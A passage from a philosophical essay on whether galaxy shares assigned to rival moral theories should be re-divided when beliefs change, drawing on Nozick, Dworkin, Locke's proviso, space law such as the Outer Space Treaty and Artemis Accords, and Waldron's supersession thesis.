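The most generous rule for A gives it 60 units more than the least generous one. The change of belief accounts for 50 of those units and the loan for 10. The Chamberlain argument protects at most the 10 units from the loan, because A did not get the other 50 from B or anyone else. They were part of A's expected share only because the decision maker expected to keep this year's beliefs.

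A could lose even the 10 units under Lloyd's method, in which she replays the past with her present credences. B would then have started this year with 90 units instead of 40. If B borrowed only because 40 units were too few for its project, it would not have needed a loan, and A would have no repayment to collect.

### Who would be interfered with?

Nozick's objection to patterned principles depends on there being a person whose life their enforcement interrupts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he based rights on the separateness of persons, an idea he shared with Rawls. A woman may sensibly have a tooth drilled to avoid a worse toothache later. A utilitarian might reason the same way about a society and impose a burden on one member to give others a larger benefit. Nozick answered that a society has no life of its own in which the benefit could make up for the burden,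 because there are "only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives".

A person who moves units from A to B within her own plans is more like someone having her own tooth drilled. She gives up something she valued under one description of what matters for something she now thinks matters more. The separateness of persons is no obstacle, because only one person is involved. If anything, Nozick's reasoning supports her choice, since he did not object to people balancing gains and losses within their own lives.

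A representative's goals are only a ranking of options that the decision maker copied from a theory, and no one's life goes worse when the representative's share shrinks. A defender of A might compare these goals to people's projects, since the encyclopedia suggests that people have rights because they have projects of their own to which they rationally devote themselves. But the decision maker could split A into two slightly different versions and have three representatives instead of two, without creating anyone who could complain.

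It is also hard to say who would owe the representative anything. The encyclopedia distinguishes a *liberty-right*, the mere absence of an obligation, from a *claim-right*, which puts someone else under an obligation. Inside the model, A's representative has a liberty-right to spend its share as it likes. A title would also require somebody with a duty not to interfere, and the only candidate is the person whose thinking the representative is supposed to describe.

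Lloyd motivates his theory with a case where the duty is easy to identify. One person knows something embarrassing about another and would like to tell a newspaper, so the other pays for a signed promise of silence. If the first person later decides that the public ought to know, the promise still binds, because the other paid for it and would suffer if it were broken. Lloyd then compares moral uncertainty to being pulled in different directions by different parts of oneself, which he says is a metaphor. The metaphor helps explain how the parts might bargain, but there is still no second person to whom a duty could be owed.

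The best candidate for a wronged party may be the decision maker's earlier self. Rawls held that different people are much more distinct from one another than the phases of one life are, which allows that the phases are somewhat distinct. A woman of sixty who abandons the cause of her youth may well feel that she is letting somebody down. But if the phases are separate enough to have rights against each other, the older woman has rights too. By the reasoning Nozick applied to taxes on earnings, the younger woman had no right to make the older one work for A. The appeal to separate selves therefore supports re-division at least as strongly as keeping the old shares.

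Real people can have claims on the money. For example, a charity may have hired staff because the decision maker promised it a grant. But that claim comes from the promise, and it would be just as strong if she had never thought of A as having a representative.

### Would A still lend?

The case for keeping old contracts can rest on the benefits of trade rather than on the representatives' rights. Trade can serve both theories, and few lenders will deal with a borrower whose debts might be cancelled.

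Suppose that a unit does 1.2 times as much good next year as this year on theory A, and 1.2 times as much good this year as next on theory B. If a loan moves 10 units from A's share to B's this year and repayment next year is certain, the repayment is worth 12 of this year's units on theory A. But if there is a one in five chance that credence in A will collapse and the decision maker will cancel the loan, the expected repayment is worth only 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so on theory A the loan should not be made. B's urgent project then goes unfunded, which is a loss on theory B too. The same risk discourages saving.

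Lloyd stipulates that the representatives expect her to enforce every contract, so the loan can still go ahead, but by A's own standards it has an expected loss of 0.4 units. This undermines much of the reason for modelling the decision as a market. Lloyd values free trade because every exchange benefits both sides, but he says this holds under ideal conditions, including perfect information.

The stipulation is also an exception to his general rule that representatives have whatever expectations about the future the decision maker's present evidence best supports. Her evidence surely includes the fact that people change their minds about morality, and she may know that she has done so herself.

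A simpler repair is to let the representatives know about the risk and set their terms accordingly. If B promises 11 units instead of 10, A can expect the equivalent of 0.8 × 11 × 1.2 = 10.56 for its 10. B receives 10 units, which it values as much as 12 of next year's, and expects to repay 8.8. Both gain, and the extra unit works like the higher interest rate a bank charges a risky borrower. A loan would fail only if the risk were so high that B could not promise enough to make it worthwhile for A.

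A's representative can be certain that A is true and still take the risk seriously, because a clever book against A might persuade the decision maker. Lloyd's representatives are certain that his oracle would endorse their own theories, but that is because the oracle is infallible, and ordinary arguments are not.

The threat to trade is therefore smaller than it first appears, but it still gives the decision maker a reason to decide in advance which contracts she will honour. She might resolve that B must always repay its loans, even if she divides all new money by her new credences. In the example, A would then get 20 units next year and B 80. She would have reason to adopt this policy because it would lead to more trades and both theories would do better on average. The policy gives A's representative no title, and the decision maker would have little reason to adopt it if she expected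 few trades.

### Dworkin's objection to starting gates

A starting-gate principle would protect A's share more directly, because credence would determine the shares only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* notes that strict egalitarians usually reject such principles, since people who start with equal shares may end up with very unequal ones.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a deeper objection in 1981. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, describes the thought experiment behind it, in which shipwrecked people on a desert island each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for the island's resources. Dworkin objected to the view that justice requires equal clamshells on the first day and nothing but free exchange from then on. The landing is only one day in their lives, so if equality is important enough to settle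 who gets what that day, it should still matter ten years later, when some have far more than others. And if free acquisition is what matters by then, it is hard to see why people could not have taken what they liked on the first day.

The objection seems even stronger for credence. If a credence of 0.6 was a good reason to set aside 60 galaxies for A, then a credence of 0.3 is an equally good reason to set aside 30. The decision maker has no special reason to keep following the credence she held when she first worked out the shares. She also can't avoid the issue by leaving the shares as they are, because if she leaves 60 galaxies with A, she is still choosing to use them for A. The encyclopedia similarly observes that a society that declines to change its economic rules is still taking a position on distributive justice.

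Dworkin's "envy test" counts a division as equal if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own, which does not require everyone to have equal wealth at every moment. Brown stresses that the bundle includes the work and talent that went into it. Suppose that Adrian and Claude are equally good farmers, but Adrian works twice as long and has a fuller barn. Claude has no complaint, because he could have done the same. He does have a complaint if Adrian gets a fuller barn from the same effort because Adrian was born with more talent. Stark (2018), in *The Presumption of Equality*, explains that Dworkin therefore denied that free exchange alone keeps an equal division equal. Dworkin wanted taxes to compensate people for this kind of bad luck, at rates modelled on the insurance they would have bought from an equal start.

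A similar distinction can be drawn for theories. If A has more units because its representative saved, the original reason for the shares gives B no claim to those savings, but if A has more because the decision maker used to believe in it, that reason now supports giving A less. This favours something like the rule that multiplies each theory's holding by the relative change in its credence.

One reply to Dworkin draws on Steiner, who combined the two requirements in a single theory. *Capitalism, Justice and Equal Starts* (Steiner 1987) assumes that justice is a matter of historical entitlement, but concludes that a capitalism that respects self-ownership must not deny anyone a certain equal payment, which they might receive at the start of life. A defender of starting gates could add that birth is not arbitrary in the way the landing was, because each person is born exactly once and people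 born later get their own payment when they arrive.

This is a reasonable defence of equal starts for people, but theories have no moment of birth that matters in the same way. A woman may first hear of A at school, take it seriously at thirty and come across a third theory, C, at fifty. If credence mattered only at the first division, C would never receive anything, however convincing she found it. If C gets a fresh start, its share must come from what A and B hold. And once she has reduced A's share because she came to believe in C, she can hardly refuse to do the same if she comes to believe in B.

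Another reply is that acting on a reason can use it up. Lloyd recommends a lottery for indivisible things, with each theory's chance of winning equal to the credence in it. Suppose that A has a 60% chance of deciding how to use a single planet, B has a 40% chance, and B wins. The decision maker still has a credence of 0.6 in A, but it would be absurd to repeat the draw every day, because the credences were a reason to hold one fair draw.

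This is a good answer to anyone who would reopen a division for no new reason. It is much less convincing if her credence in B then drops to 0.01 and the planet is still untouched. A second draw would not repeat the first, because the odds would be different, and without a second draw she would be leaving the planet to a theory she is almost sure is false. So the reply supports the representatives' trades while beliefs stay the same, but gives those trades little protection when beliefs change.

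### Units already spent

In the loan example, A spent 50 units this year, 40 more than it would have received at next year's credence of 0.1. B's representative might ask for compensation out of A's future shares, arguing that the decision maker now sees that she gave A too much.

A thief who has spent the money still owes it, so it would not be enough to answer that the units are gone. Steiner argues that a debt of this kind can even outlast the people involved. His example is a woman who lost a professional income to sex discrimination. Without the discrimination, she might have had fewer children or none, so her actual grandchildren cannot say they would have been richer. But the income would have reached somebody, through her purchases or her will, and Steiner thinks restitution is due to whoever would have it now.

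The principle of rectification does not support B's request, because the decision maker broke no rule. When she gave A its units, her credence in A was 0.6, and the split was appropriate to what she believed.

B's supporters might answer that if B is true, it was true all along, so the units were always B's. Someone who honestly buys a stolen painting may likewise have to return it. But the painting belonged to someone before the theft, and B never owned A's units. Under credence-proportional division, a theory gets its share because somebody has some credence in it. If truth determined the shares, the true theory would have owned everything from the start, and nobody could have applied the rule without already knowing which theory was true.

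Lloyd's method gives the same result, since the decision maker replays the past only to find out what to do now. She does not deduct what A actually spent, so, leaving the loan aside, A's representative gets 10 units next year and does not start 30 units in debt. But she can still decide how to use any units that A saved.

Her new beliefs may still imply that she owes something to real beings. Suppose that, according to B, hens have rights, and that she used some of A's units to build cages. She may come to think that she owes something to the hens still in them. She would owe it to the hens, not to B's representative, and she could use B's present share to open the cages.

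## Whether anyone can come to own unclaimed planets and stars

Real people can have titles to property in a way that the representatives of moral theories cannot, but on Nozick's theory every title must originate justly. Nobody can buy or inherit a galaxy until somebody owns it, so the first title would have to come from the principle of acquisition. Nozick's unfinished discussion of that principle takes up about eight pages and begins with the English philosopher John Locke's 1690 account of property.

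### Mixing labour with a planet

Locke held that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it. For example, a settler makes wild land hers by clearing and ploughing it. One explanation is that she already owns her labour, so when she mixes it with the soil, her ownership extends to the land.

Nozick asked how much a person comes to own by working on something unclaimed. If an astronaut clears a plot on Mars, does he own the plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe? Building a fence seems to give the builder only the fence and the ground beneath it, though people who fence land mean to claim the land inside. The problem is worse for galaxies. Suppose the A party lands one probe in each of its 60 galaxies, and each probe builds a base on one planet. If A owns only what its probes have worked on, it owns 60 building sites, and anyone can still claim the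 billions of stars around each site.

Nozick also doubted that mixing explains ownership at all. If someone pours a can of his tomato juice into the sea, he mixes something he owns with something he doesn't, but he just loses the juice and doesn't come to own the sea.

Perhaps labour creates ownership because it makes things more valuable. Nozick asked why, in that case, the worker should own the whole object and not just the value she added. If an untouched planet is worth 100 and a settler's work raises its value to 110, she is responsible for only 10. He dismissed schemes that reward only the added value because he thought nobody had devised a workable one. Vallentyne sees no difficulty in principle. The settler could own the whole planet if she paid other people its untouched market value, which an auction might determine. She would pay for the 100, perhaps through a yearly rent, and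 keep the 10.

Vallentyne would also drop the labour requirement and let people acquire resources by publicly claiming a clearly specified set of them. This settles the boundaries of each claim, but anyone with a catalogue of galaxies could claim all 100. Whether such a claim succeeds would then depend almost entirely on the Lockean proviso, the other condition that Locke and Nozick placed on acquisition.

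### Enough and as good for others

When someone comes to own a path that everyone was free to walk on, others need permission to use it. Nobody has reason to mind if someone takes a grain of sand from the beach at Coney Island, because plenty is left. Locke therefore required people who claim unowned things to leave "enough and as good" for others.

When the supply is limited, this condition seems to rule out ownership altogether. Suppose people take the 100 galaxies one at a time until none is left. The next person, Zoe, finds nothing to take. The last taker left her worse off, so his claim was invalid. But if he had no right to take a galaxy, then the taker before him left him worse off by taking the last one anyone could rightfully claim. The same reasoning defeats every earlier claim, back to the first.

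Nozick avoided this result by separating two kinds of loss. Zoe has lost the chance to acquire a galaxy, and she may also have lost the freedom to use one without owning it. His proviso counts only the loss of free use, which other benefits can offset. A claim can therefore be valid if it leaves Zoe something to use, or if she gains enough from the owners' activities or compensation to be no worse off overall.

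Vallentyne takes Nozick's baseline for being "no worse off" to be how well people would live if the thing had stayed unowned. Nozick thought people easily exceed this baseline under private property. It puts resources in the hands of people who use them efficiently, lets someone with a new idea try it without having to persuade one central authority, and gives unpopular people more than one possible employer. It also leads some owners to hold resources back for future markets, which helps people who come later. He admitted, however, that the baseline needed more investigation than he could give it.

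Nozick wanted to know how much original acquisition matters to an economy, but the only figure he could offer was David Friedman's suggestion that unimproved land and raw materials account for at most 5% of US national income. If that is right, most income on Earth comes from what people do, and the rules for taking natural resources matter less than they might seem. But an untouched galaxy contains only matter and energy that nobody made, so a mistake in those rules would affect almost everything people divide there.

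Nozick's low baseline permits very unequal divisions. Suppose that in a world without ownership, B's supporters would have lives worth 10 on some scale. Party A takes 99 of the 100 galaxies, and trade with A raises the lives of B's supporters to 12, while A's supporters reach 1,000. This satisfies Nozick's proviso because B's supporters are better off than they would be without ownership. The permanent underclass that *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to would be rich by 2026 standards, and so probably well above Nozick's baseline. Anyone who shares the objection therefore needs a stricter proviso than his.

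### The last waterhole in the desert

Nozick's proviso is also stricter because it continues to apply after the acquisition. He imagined a man who fairly acquired one of several waterholes in a desert when there was enough water for everyone. If all the other waterholes dry up, the man may no longer charge whatever he likes for water, even though this is not his fault. Similarly, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked castaway off it as a trespasser.

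Nozick wrote that every title carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso, so in these cases the owner lacks the right from the start rather than having it overridden by an emergency. When an emergency does override a right, the owner is usually still owed something. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard should pay for the broken window, because she infringed the owner's right. The man with the waterhole has no similar complaint about being unable to charge high prices in a drought, because his title never included a right to do so.

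So even on the theory most favourable to owners, later events can limit a title that was valid when the owner acquired it. A supporter of re-division might ask why a change of moral opinion should not limit A's title, just as a drought limits the waterhole owner's.

But a fall in A's support does not necessarily trigger the proviso. Even if B's supporters then have less than they would like, they are below the baseline only if they would be better off in a world where nobody owned any galaxies.

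The remedy is also different. The owner has to let thirsty people drink on reasonable terms, but Nozick did not say that the owner must give them part of the waterhole. If some disaster destroyed all of B's galaxies, A would have to take in the survivors or sell them energy at a fair price. It would owe them this whether its support was 90% or 10%, and it would still own its 60 galaxies.

Nozick added in a footnote that matters would be different if the man's waterhole had survived because he had taken special precautions, but he did not explain how different. If A's galaxies survived the disaster only because A had paid for defences that B thought too expensive, A could presumably ask for more in return for its help.

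Another of Nozick's cases may fit space even better. Someone finds a new substance in a remote place, discovers that it treats a disease, and takes the entire supply. At first he makes nobody worse off, because without him nobody would have had it. But as the years pass, it becomes more likely that somebody else would have found it. Nozick suggested that this might limit the finder's title, for example by restricting his right to leave the substance to his heirs. He gave a similar reason for putting time limits on patents.

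Suppose that A's probes reach a galaxy a thousand years before B's could have. For those thousand years, A's ownership takes nothing from B, since B could not have used the galaxy. Nozick's reasoning seems to secure A's ownership for that period, but A can keep the whole galaxy forever only if B's supporters do at least as well as they would have with free use of it. A's title might therefore weaken on a date that depends on the speed of B's ships, even if nobody's views have changed.

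### Other starting points

Libertarians have defended several provisos besides Nozick's. Vallentyne describes a range of views, all of which accept that people own themselves. Some right-libertarians, such as Jan Narveson and Murray Rothbard, impose no proviso, so whoever gets to a thing first owns it. Left-libertarians think everyone has a more equal claim to natural resources. Hillel Steiner holds that people who take something must leave enough for others to have an equally valuable share. Michael Otsuka and Vallentyne hold that they must leave enough for others to have an equally good opportunity for wellbeing. Another possibility, outside this range, is that humanity already owns everything jointly, so nobody may take anything without general consent.

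To compare these views, suppose there are 100 people and 100 equally valuable galaxies. Sixty people support A and 40 support B, but A's supporters have faster ships and reach 80 galaxies first. Later, 30 of A's supporters come to accept B. Separately, suppose 25 children are born.

| Starting point | First division | After 30 people change their minds | After 25 children are born |
|---|---|---|---|
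| First come, first served | 80 for the A party, 20 for the B party | No change | Nothing for the children unless someone gives it to them |
| Nozick's proviso | The same, if nobody falls below the baseline | No change | The same, if the children do not fall below the baseline |
| Equal shares | One galaxy for each person | Each person keeps one galaxy, so 70 people can use theirs for B | The fair share falls to 0.8 of a galaxy |
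| Equal opportunity for wellbeing | More for people with worse prospects | No change unless people's prospects change | Shares shrink to make room |
| Joint ownership | Nothing until everyone agrees | Whatever the agreement specifies | The children may have a veto as well |

Under equal shares, A's supporters are due 60 galaxies because there are 60 of them. A division by support would give them the same number, but under equal shares each would still receive one galaxy if they believed in B or in nothing. As long as they hold their galaxies individually, a change of mind creates little conflict between ownership and belief.

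Vallentyne would let A keep its 20 extra galaxies if it paid the others the galaxies' competitive value. The World Economic Forum (2016) published a similar idea for space mining, in which an international body would collect the income and pay everyone a dividend. The idea is modeled on Alaska's public fund, which draws most of its revenue from oil field leases and paid a dividend of $2,072 in 2015. Collecting such payments across a galaxy would be much harder. Forethought points out that governments now pay for public goods by taxing people within their reach, and that nobody could easily do this in space without a central authority.

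The wellbeing version can differ from equal shares even when nobody arrives first. Suppose that 20 of B's supporters have disabilities and need twice as much as everyone else to have equally good prospects. They get about 1.67 galaxies each, and the other 80 people get about 0.83 each. A's supporters then get 50 galaxies in total, and so do B's. The shares depend on people's needs, and the number of people who believe in A or B has no separate effect.

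Joint ownership gives every person a veto, which favours some value systems over others. B's supporters want to leave most galaxies as they are, so any one of them can get almost everything they want by refusing every proposal. First come, first served has the opposite bias because it favours people who want to fill galaxies quickly.

Nozick also objected that defenders of joint ownership, like defenders of private property, must explain how ownership arises. If the inhabitants of a region jointly own its minerals, for example, they must have some right to them that people elsewhere lack. Nobody is known to live in most of the galaxies that humanity might divide, so a title held by all humans needs as much explanation as a title held by one. The natural answer is that no human has a better claim than any other, but this supports equal shares equally well, and equal shares do not let one person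 stop everybody else from using anything.

"First come, first served" seems the weakest starting point for dividing galaxies. A party may arrive first only because it had more money when the first ships left. Nozick's case for private property is stronger, but it mostly concerns what owners do with things after they take them. If an owner paid rent on the value of an untouched galaxy, she would still keep whatever she gained by improving it, so Nozick's arguments about efficiency and experiment do not show that she should get the untouched galaxy free.

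### People who did not agree

A and B might hope to avoid these disputes by signing an agreement. Suppose they sign one without inviting a third group, C, whose members were free to use any of the 100 galaxies before the agreement. A can give up its own freedom to use B's galaxies, and B can give up its freedom to use A's, but neither can give up C's freedom.

This follows from Nozick's general view of rights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that people have moral rights before they make any contract, and that their own actions and interactions expand or reduce these rights. For example, two boxers who agree to a match give up their rights not to be hit by each other, but their agreement doesn't permit them to hit the referee.

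The agreement therefore gives A and B claims against each other. To have a title against C as well, A must acquire the galaxies in a way that binds people who never consented. Locke's and Nozick's principles of acquisition are supposed to do this, which is why they need a proviso to protect outsiders. Whether C must respect A's title depends on whether A meets the conditions of acquisition, not on its contract with B. C could still object if A and B divided everything between themselves and left C with less than the correct proviso requires.

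People who are not yet born pose a harder problem because they cannot give consent. If joint ownership required their consent, nobody could ever take anything. Present people might appoint trustees to speak for them, but the trustees could only guess what they would accept. If present people leave future generations out, the joint owners are a larger version of A and B, making an agreement at other people's expense.

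A proviso can protect future people without anyone having to consult them. Vallentyne argues that any proviso, however strict, must limit a title for as long as the title lasts. Nozick's version is difficult to apply to future people, however, because many of them would not exist if nobody had settled the galaxies. A girl born in one of A's galaxies cannot easily complain that its ownership made her worse off, because her parents would probably never have met if it had stayed unowned.

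The equal-share proviso avoids this difficulty because it compares her share with what other people have. When the 25 children arrive, there are 125 people and 100 galaxies, so a fair share is 0.8 of a galaxy. Each of the original 100 owners then has 0.2 too much, so together they owe the value of 20 galaxies, which is exactly enough to give each child 0.8. They could pay this as rent and stay where they are. On this view, too, a title can be sound at the start and cost its holder more later, but here the cost rises because more people arrive, whatever they believe.

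### What the law lets people own

Present law gives A no title to a galaxy. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by any means, expressly including use and occupation. These are close to the acts by which Locke thought people acquire land. A state can therefore work Martian soil for a century without gaining sovereignty over it. Under Article I, every state may explore and use space and must have free access to all areas of celestial bodies, which is hard to reconcile with an owner's right to keep others out.

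The treaty does not expressly state who owns ice dug out of the Moon. Under the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–90* (2015), an American who recovers a space resource commercially may own, use and sell what she has "obtained", subject to the country's international obligations. She can do so without owning the celestial body it came from, much as a fisherman can sell his catch without owning the sea. Congress also declared that the United States does not, by this law, claim sovereignty over any celestial body or ownership of one.

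The law's wording leaves some doubt about what a company can own. It defines a space resource as an "abiotic" (non-living) resource in place in outer space, such as water or minerals. An article in The Space Review points out that land is not alive either, so it fits the definition. Durrani (2019), in *Interpreting "Space Resources Obtained"*, favours an "already-obtained" interpretation, which suggests that a company has rights only in what it has already taken. Durrani also argues that a state which confers property rights over space resources is in effect claiming sovereignty. If so, the disclaimer does not remove the conflict with Article II.

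The distinction between extracted material and celestial bodies also becomes less useful as the scale increases. A company that removes a few tonnes of ice from the Moon leaves the Moon almost entirely intact. A company that breaks up a small asteroid and sells all of it has owned every piece without owning the asteroid. If a party surrounded a star with collectors and used all of its light, it could likewise claim to own only the energy it had gathered. A rule that lets people keep whatever they extract would then leave the star useless to everyone else. Nozick's proviso would apply whether someone took the material or the body itself, because it depends on how other people fare, not on what the taker calls her property.

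The same distinction appears in NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of principles for civil activity on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. The countries that sign affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They may announce "safety zones" around their operations, in which others should coordinate with them to avoid harmful interference. A zone must end when the operation does, and the signatories promise to respect free access to all areas. A zone therefore gives its holder some protection for the work, but no title to the ground. However, the Accords set no maximum length for an operation, so a mine that ran for a thousand years could have a safety zone for all that time.

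The Accords are a political commitment, not a treaty. On 28 October, Shaw (2026) reported in *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* that Vietnam was the 78th country to sign. Legal scholars disagree about what the signatures achieve. Frans von der Dunk thinks the United States is trying to build consensus around its own reading of the treaty, while Stephan Hobe sees an attempt to legitimise a departure from it.

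This disagreement stems from an older one about whether space belongs to everyone. Common Wealth argues that the treaty already makes space a commons, and that corporate lobbying is eroding this status. In *Is space a Global Common?*, Martinez and Johnson (2026) think that fewer countries now accept the idea, which makes it less useful for developing shared rules. The United States rejected the idea in a 2020 executive order, which appears in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*.

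The order also rejects the 1979 Moon Agreement, which only 18 countries had ratified when the order was issued, compared with the 109 that had joined the Outer Space Treaty. It instructs the Secretary of State to object if anyone treats the agreement as customary international law, which can bind countries that never signed. C could make the same objection to the bargain between A and B, and so can any country that has not signed the Accords, since an agreement among 78 governments does not by itself reduce the freedom of the others to use the Moon.

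## What an agreed division among persons binds

An agreement can bind only the people who signed it. Suppose that the ten people concerned all sign an agreement to divide 100 galaxies equally, so each has a title to 10. Six favour value system A and four favour B. All ten respect the division for a generation, and then three of A's supporters come to accept B.

### Titles held by persons and titles held by causes

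Before the conversions, people use 60 galaxies for A. Afterwards they use 30 for A and 70 for B, because the three converts put their own galaxies to a new use. The way the galaxies are used has changed exactly in line with people's beliefs, and everyone still owns the same galaxies.

The result would be different if A's six supporters had pooled their galaxies in a trust whose trustees had to use them for A even if members later changed their minds. The trust would still have 60 galaxies after three members converted.

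| | Galaxies used for A before | Galaxies used for A after | Galaxies the three converts control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person holds a title to 10 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| A trust bound to A holds 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Nozick's theory seems to favour the trust. Each convert once owned 10 galaxies and freely gave them away, just as the fans freely paid to see Chamberlain. A fan who later loses interest in basketball cannot reclaim his money. The three members who stayed can also argue that they gave up their own galaxies only because the others did the same.

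But suppose those three agreed to release the converts from the arrangement. Nobody would be left to object, since A is a value system and not a person. English courts face a similar difficulty when someone leaves money in trust for an abstract purpose. They generally refuse to enforce the trust unless it is charitable, because nobody has standing to demand that the trustees perform it. For charities, the Attorney General can do so. So even a cause that has its own property needs living people willing to enforce its title.

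In a Scottish church dispute, judges upheld a title tied to a doctrine, and Parliament then re-divided the property. In 1900 the great majority of the Free Church of Scotland joined another church, and a small minority refused because they thought the majority had abandoned the founding principles. The House of Lords ruled in 1904 that the minority owned the church's property, since earlier members had given it to support those principles. The minority could not use all the buildings and funds it had won, and in 1905 Parliament passed an Act under which commissioners divided them between the two churches.

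Rival faiths have also mixed the two kinds of title in one agreement. Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, a secular prince in the Holy Roman Empire who became a Lutheran kept his territory, but a prince-bishop who converted had to give up his office and lands, which stayed with the Catholic Church. Protestants had never fully accepted the rule about bishops. When the Archbishop of Cologne converted in 1582 and tried to keep his lands, a five-year war followed.

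Personal titles avoid this kind of conflict but make joint projects fragile. If A's supporters plan a project that needs 50 galaxies, none of them can start it alone, and all six might hesitate if any two could later withdraw. A trust could let members who leave take half of what they put in. The three converts would then withdraw 15 galaxies, leaving 45 for A and 55 for B.

### What lasting titles are good for

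The most familiar reason for letting holders keep what they have is that it lets people plan. Suppose a farmer has a 5% chance each year of losing her land because opinion shifts. If she plants an orchard that takes ten years to bear fruit, she has about a 60% chance of still owning it at the first harvest and about an 8% chance of owning it after fifty years. She may well decide to grow a quick crop such as lettuce instead.

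This is a good argument for predictable titles, but not necessarily for permanent ones, since a tenant with a secure forty-year lease will plant orchards too. The argument also depends on there being people with plans. If all six members leave A's trust, the trustees may still want to finish what they started, but nobody who gave the galaxies is relying on them to do so.

Lasting titles also help people trust one another. If B's supporters are allowed to take 30 of A's galaxies when opinion changes, A's supporters got much less from the agreement than they thought. If they had known, they might have asked for more or refused to sign. But this reason supports protecting only what the parties promised.

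An older argument, based on peace, appears in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). There, David Hume considered a rule that would give each thing to the person best suited to have it. He rejected it because several people may suit the same thing, and because people judge such questions in their own favour. He thought such an uncertain rule was incompatible with peace, and that holdings should change hands only with the owner's consent.

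A rule that moves one galaxy for every percentage point of support has the same weakness. A's leaders would have a reason to hide defections and keep B's books away from children, and B's leaders would have a reason to bribe people to join. Whichever side expected to shrink might prefer to fight while it was still strong. Under a fixed division, people can argue about morality without risking their galaxies.

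But a fixed division can also come to threaten peace. If 97% of people came to accept B and a trust still used 60% of the galaxies for A, the trustees would need a lot of force or goodwill to keep those galaxies. Hume's argument supports whichever rule people will continue to accept, which may not be the one they accepted at the start.

A permanent trust also hinders moral progress. The founders of A's trust may have been wrong about what matters, and they may have discovered this themselves. People who hold their own titles can change how they use their galaxies when a good argument persuades them, but a permanent trust prevents this even if the argument persuades every founder.

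### Compromise between people who disagree

Security and persuasion are both important in recent writing about the far future. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how people might reach a very good future if only a few possible futures are that good. The essay, part of MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), compares humanity to a ship searching for a small, distant island. The crew can send out smaller boats, and the expedition can succeed without everyone reaching the island. MacAskill and Moorhouse think success would most likely come from partial agreement about what is good, combined with trade or compromise with everyone else.

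For this to work, people need secure holdings, because nobody pays much for something that the seller may lose next year. The people who come to the right moral view must also have something to trade. Suppose B is right and most people gradually see this. If they own their galaxies personally, each convert adds 10 to what B's supporters can use or exchange. If A's trust has locked up 60, B's supporters have only the other 40 to bargain with, however many people join them.

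Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes another possible gain from agreement. A million people each decide whether to fill a distant galaxy with simulations of themselves or use it to create something that everyone values. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1, and a galaxy devoted to the shared good at 0.001, whoever owns it. Acting alone, everyone chooses the simulations and gets 1. If they all choose the shared good, everyone gets 1,000.

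The essay tentatively concludes that this favours making it easier for people to coordinate and spreading power fairly widely, because spreading power creates more gains from trade. A single owner of all million galaxies would compare 1 with 0.001 for each galaxy and have nobody to trade with.

Such a deal is hard to apply when people's beliefs change. Suppose that 100,000 people sincerely stop caring about the shared good. If they withdraw, the others still get 900 each, and it seems harsh to make the dissenters keep contributing. But if a change of mind is enough to release people, everyone has a reason to fake one, because someone who withdraws gains 1 and loses only 0.001. The participants would therefore have to penalize leaving or hold people to the contract even when their beliefs have changed.

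The AI Futures Project and its critics still disagree about how permanent to make the first titles. Guardians of the kind Forethought proposes would make a bad choice harder to correct.

### Waldron on changed circumstances

Even rights that people meant to be permanent may depend on conditions that do not last. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued this in a series of articles since 1992. Harrison (2021) explains in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that Waldron was writing about land that white settlers took from indigenous peoples in North America, Australia and New Zealand, especially Māori land in his home country.

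Christie's *Supersession of indigenous understandings of justice and morals* quotes Waldron's original definition of a *superseded* injustice. An act may be unjust in the circumstances at the time, but if those circumstances change, its continuing effect may become just, and the injustice is then superseded. Waldron's *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* describes a situation that was unjust when it arose but later coincides with what justice requires.

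He illustrates this with two groups that each own a waterhole, when there is enough water for both. The first group forces its way into the second group's waterhole, which is unjust. Then the first group's own waterhole dries up. Its members would now have a right to share the second group's water even if they had never trespassed, so their continued use of it is no longer unjust.

The second group matters more here than the trespassers because its members acquired their waterhole honestly and did nothing wrong, yet have lost the right to keep others out. Nozick reached a similar result through his proviso. Waldron extends it to any title, which may depend on background conditions such as how many people there are and how much they need.

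B's supporters could argue that a change of moral opinion is one of these conditions, since Waldron wrote that everything depends on which circumstances are morally significant. But his own examples concern scarcity, as Nozick's drought does, and a change of opinion does not by itself leave anyone short of anything.

Conversions can have material effects, though. If five of the six members of A's trust change their minds, the one who stays has 60 galaxies devoted to her cause, while the five who left have none. Those five might have a claim based on Waldron's argument, especially if they can't support themselves. But their claim would come from need, and would be just as strong if they had come to believe in nothing. It would also be satisfied once they had enough, which might take only a few galaxies.

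Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron has shown only that supersession can happen in certain limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia is a clear case. Others object that many wrongs against indigenous peoples are still going on, so there is no purely historic injustice to supersede.

Reibold (2019), in *Why indigenous land rights have not been superseded*, defends partial restitution, which returns to the original owners any rights that newcomers do not need. Supersession may also be temporary, since the reason for sharing a waterhole disappears when the rain returns. Under these limits, B's supporters could use ten of A's galaxies after a disaster, but no others, and only until the supporters had recovered.

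Waldron has also applied the idea to agreements. Turtle Talk's *Article on the Treaty of Waitangi* reports his suggestion that changed conditions could in effect end the 1840 treaty between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, and notes a critical response by Mark Bennett and Nicole Roughan. The legal doctrine is *rebus sic stantibus*, roughly "things standing as they are". Turtle Talk compares the argument to American court decisions that seem to nullify Indian treaty rights because time has passed and politics has changed. The danger is that the stronger party will decide when circumstances have changed enough.

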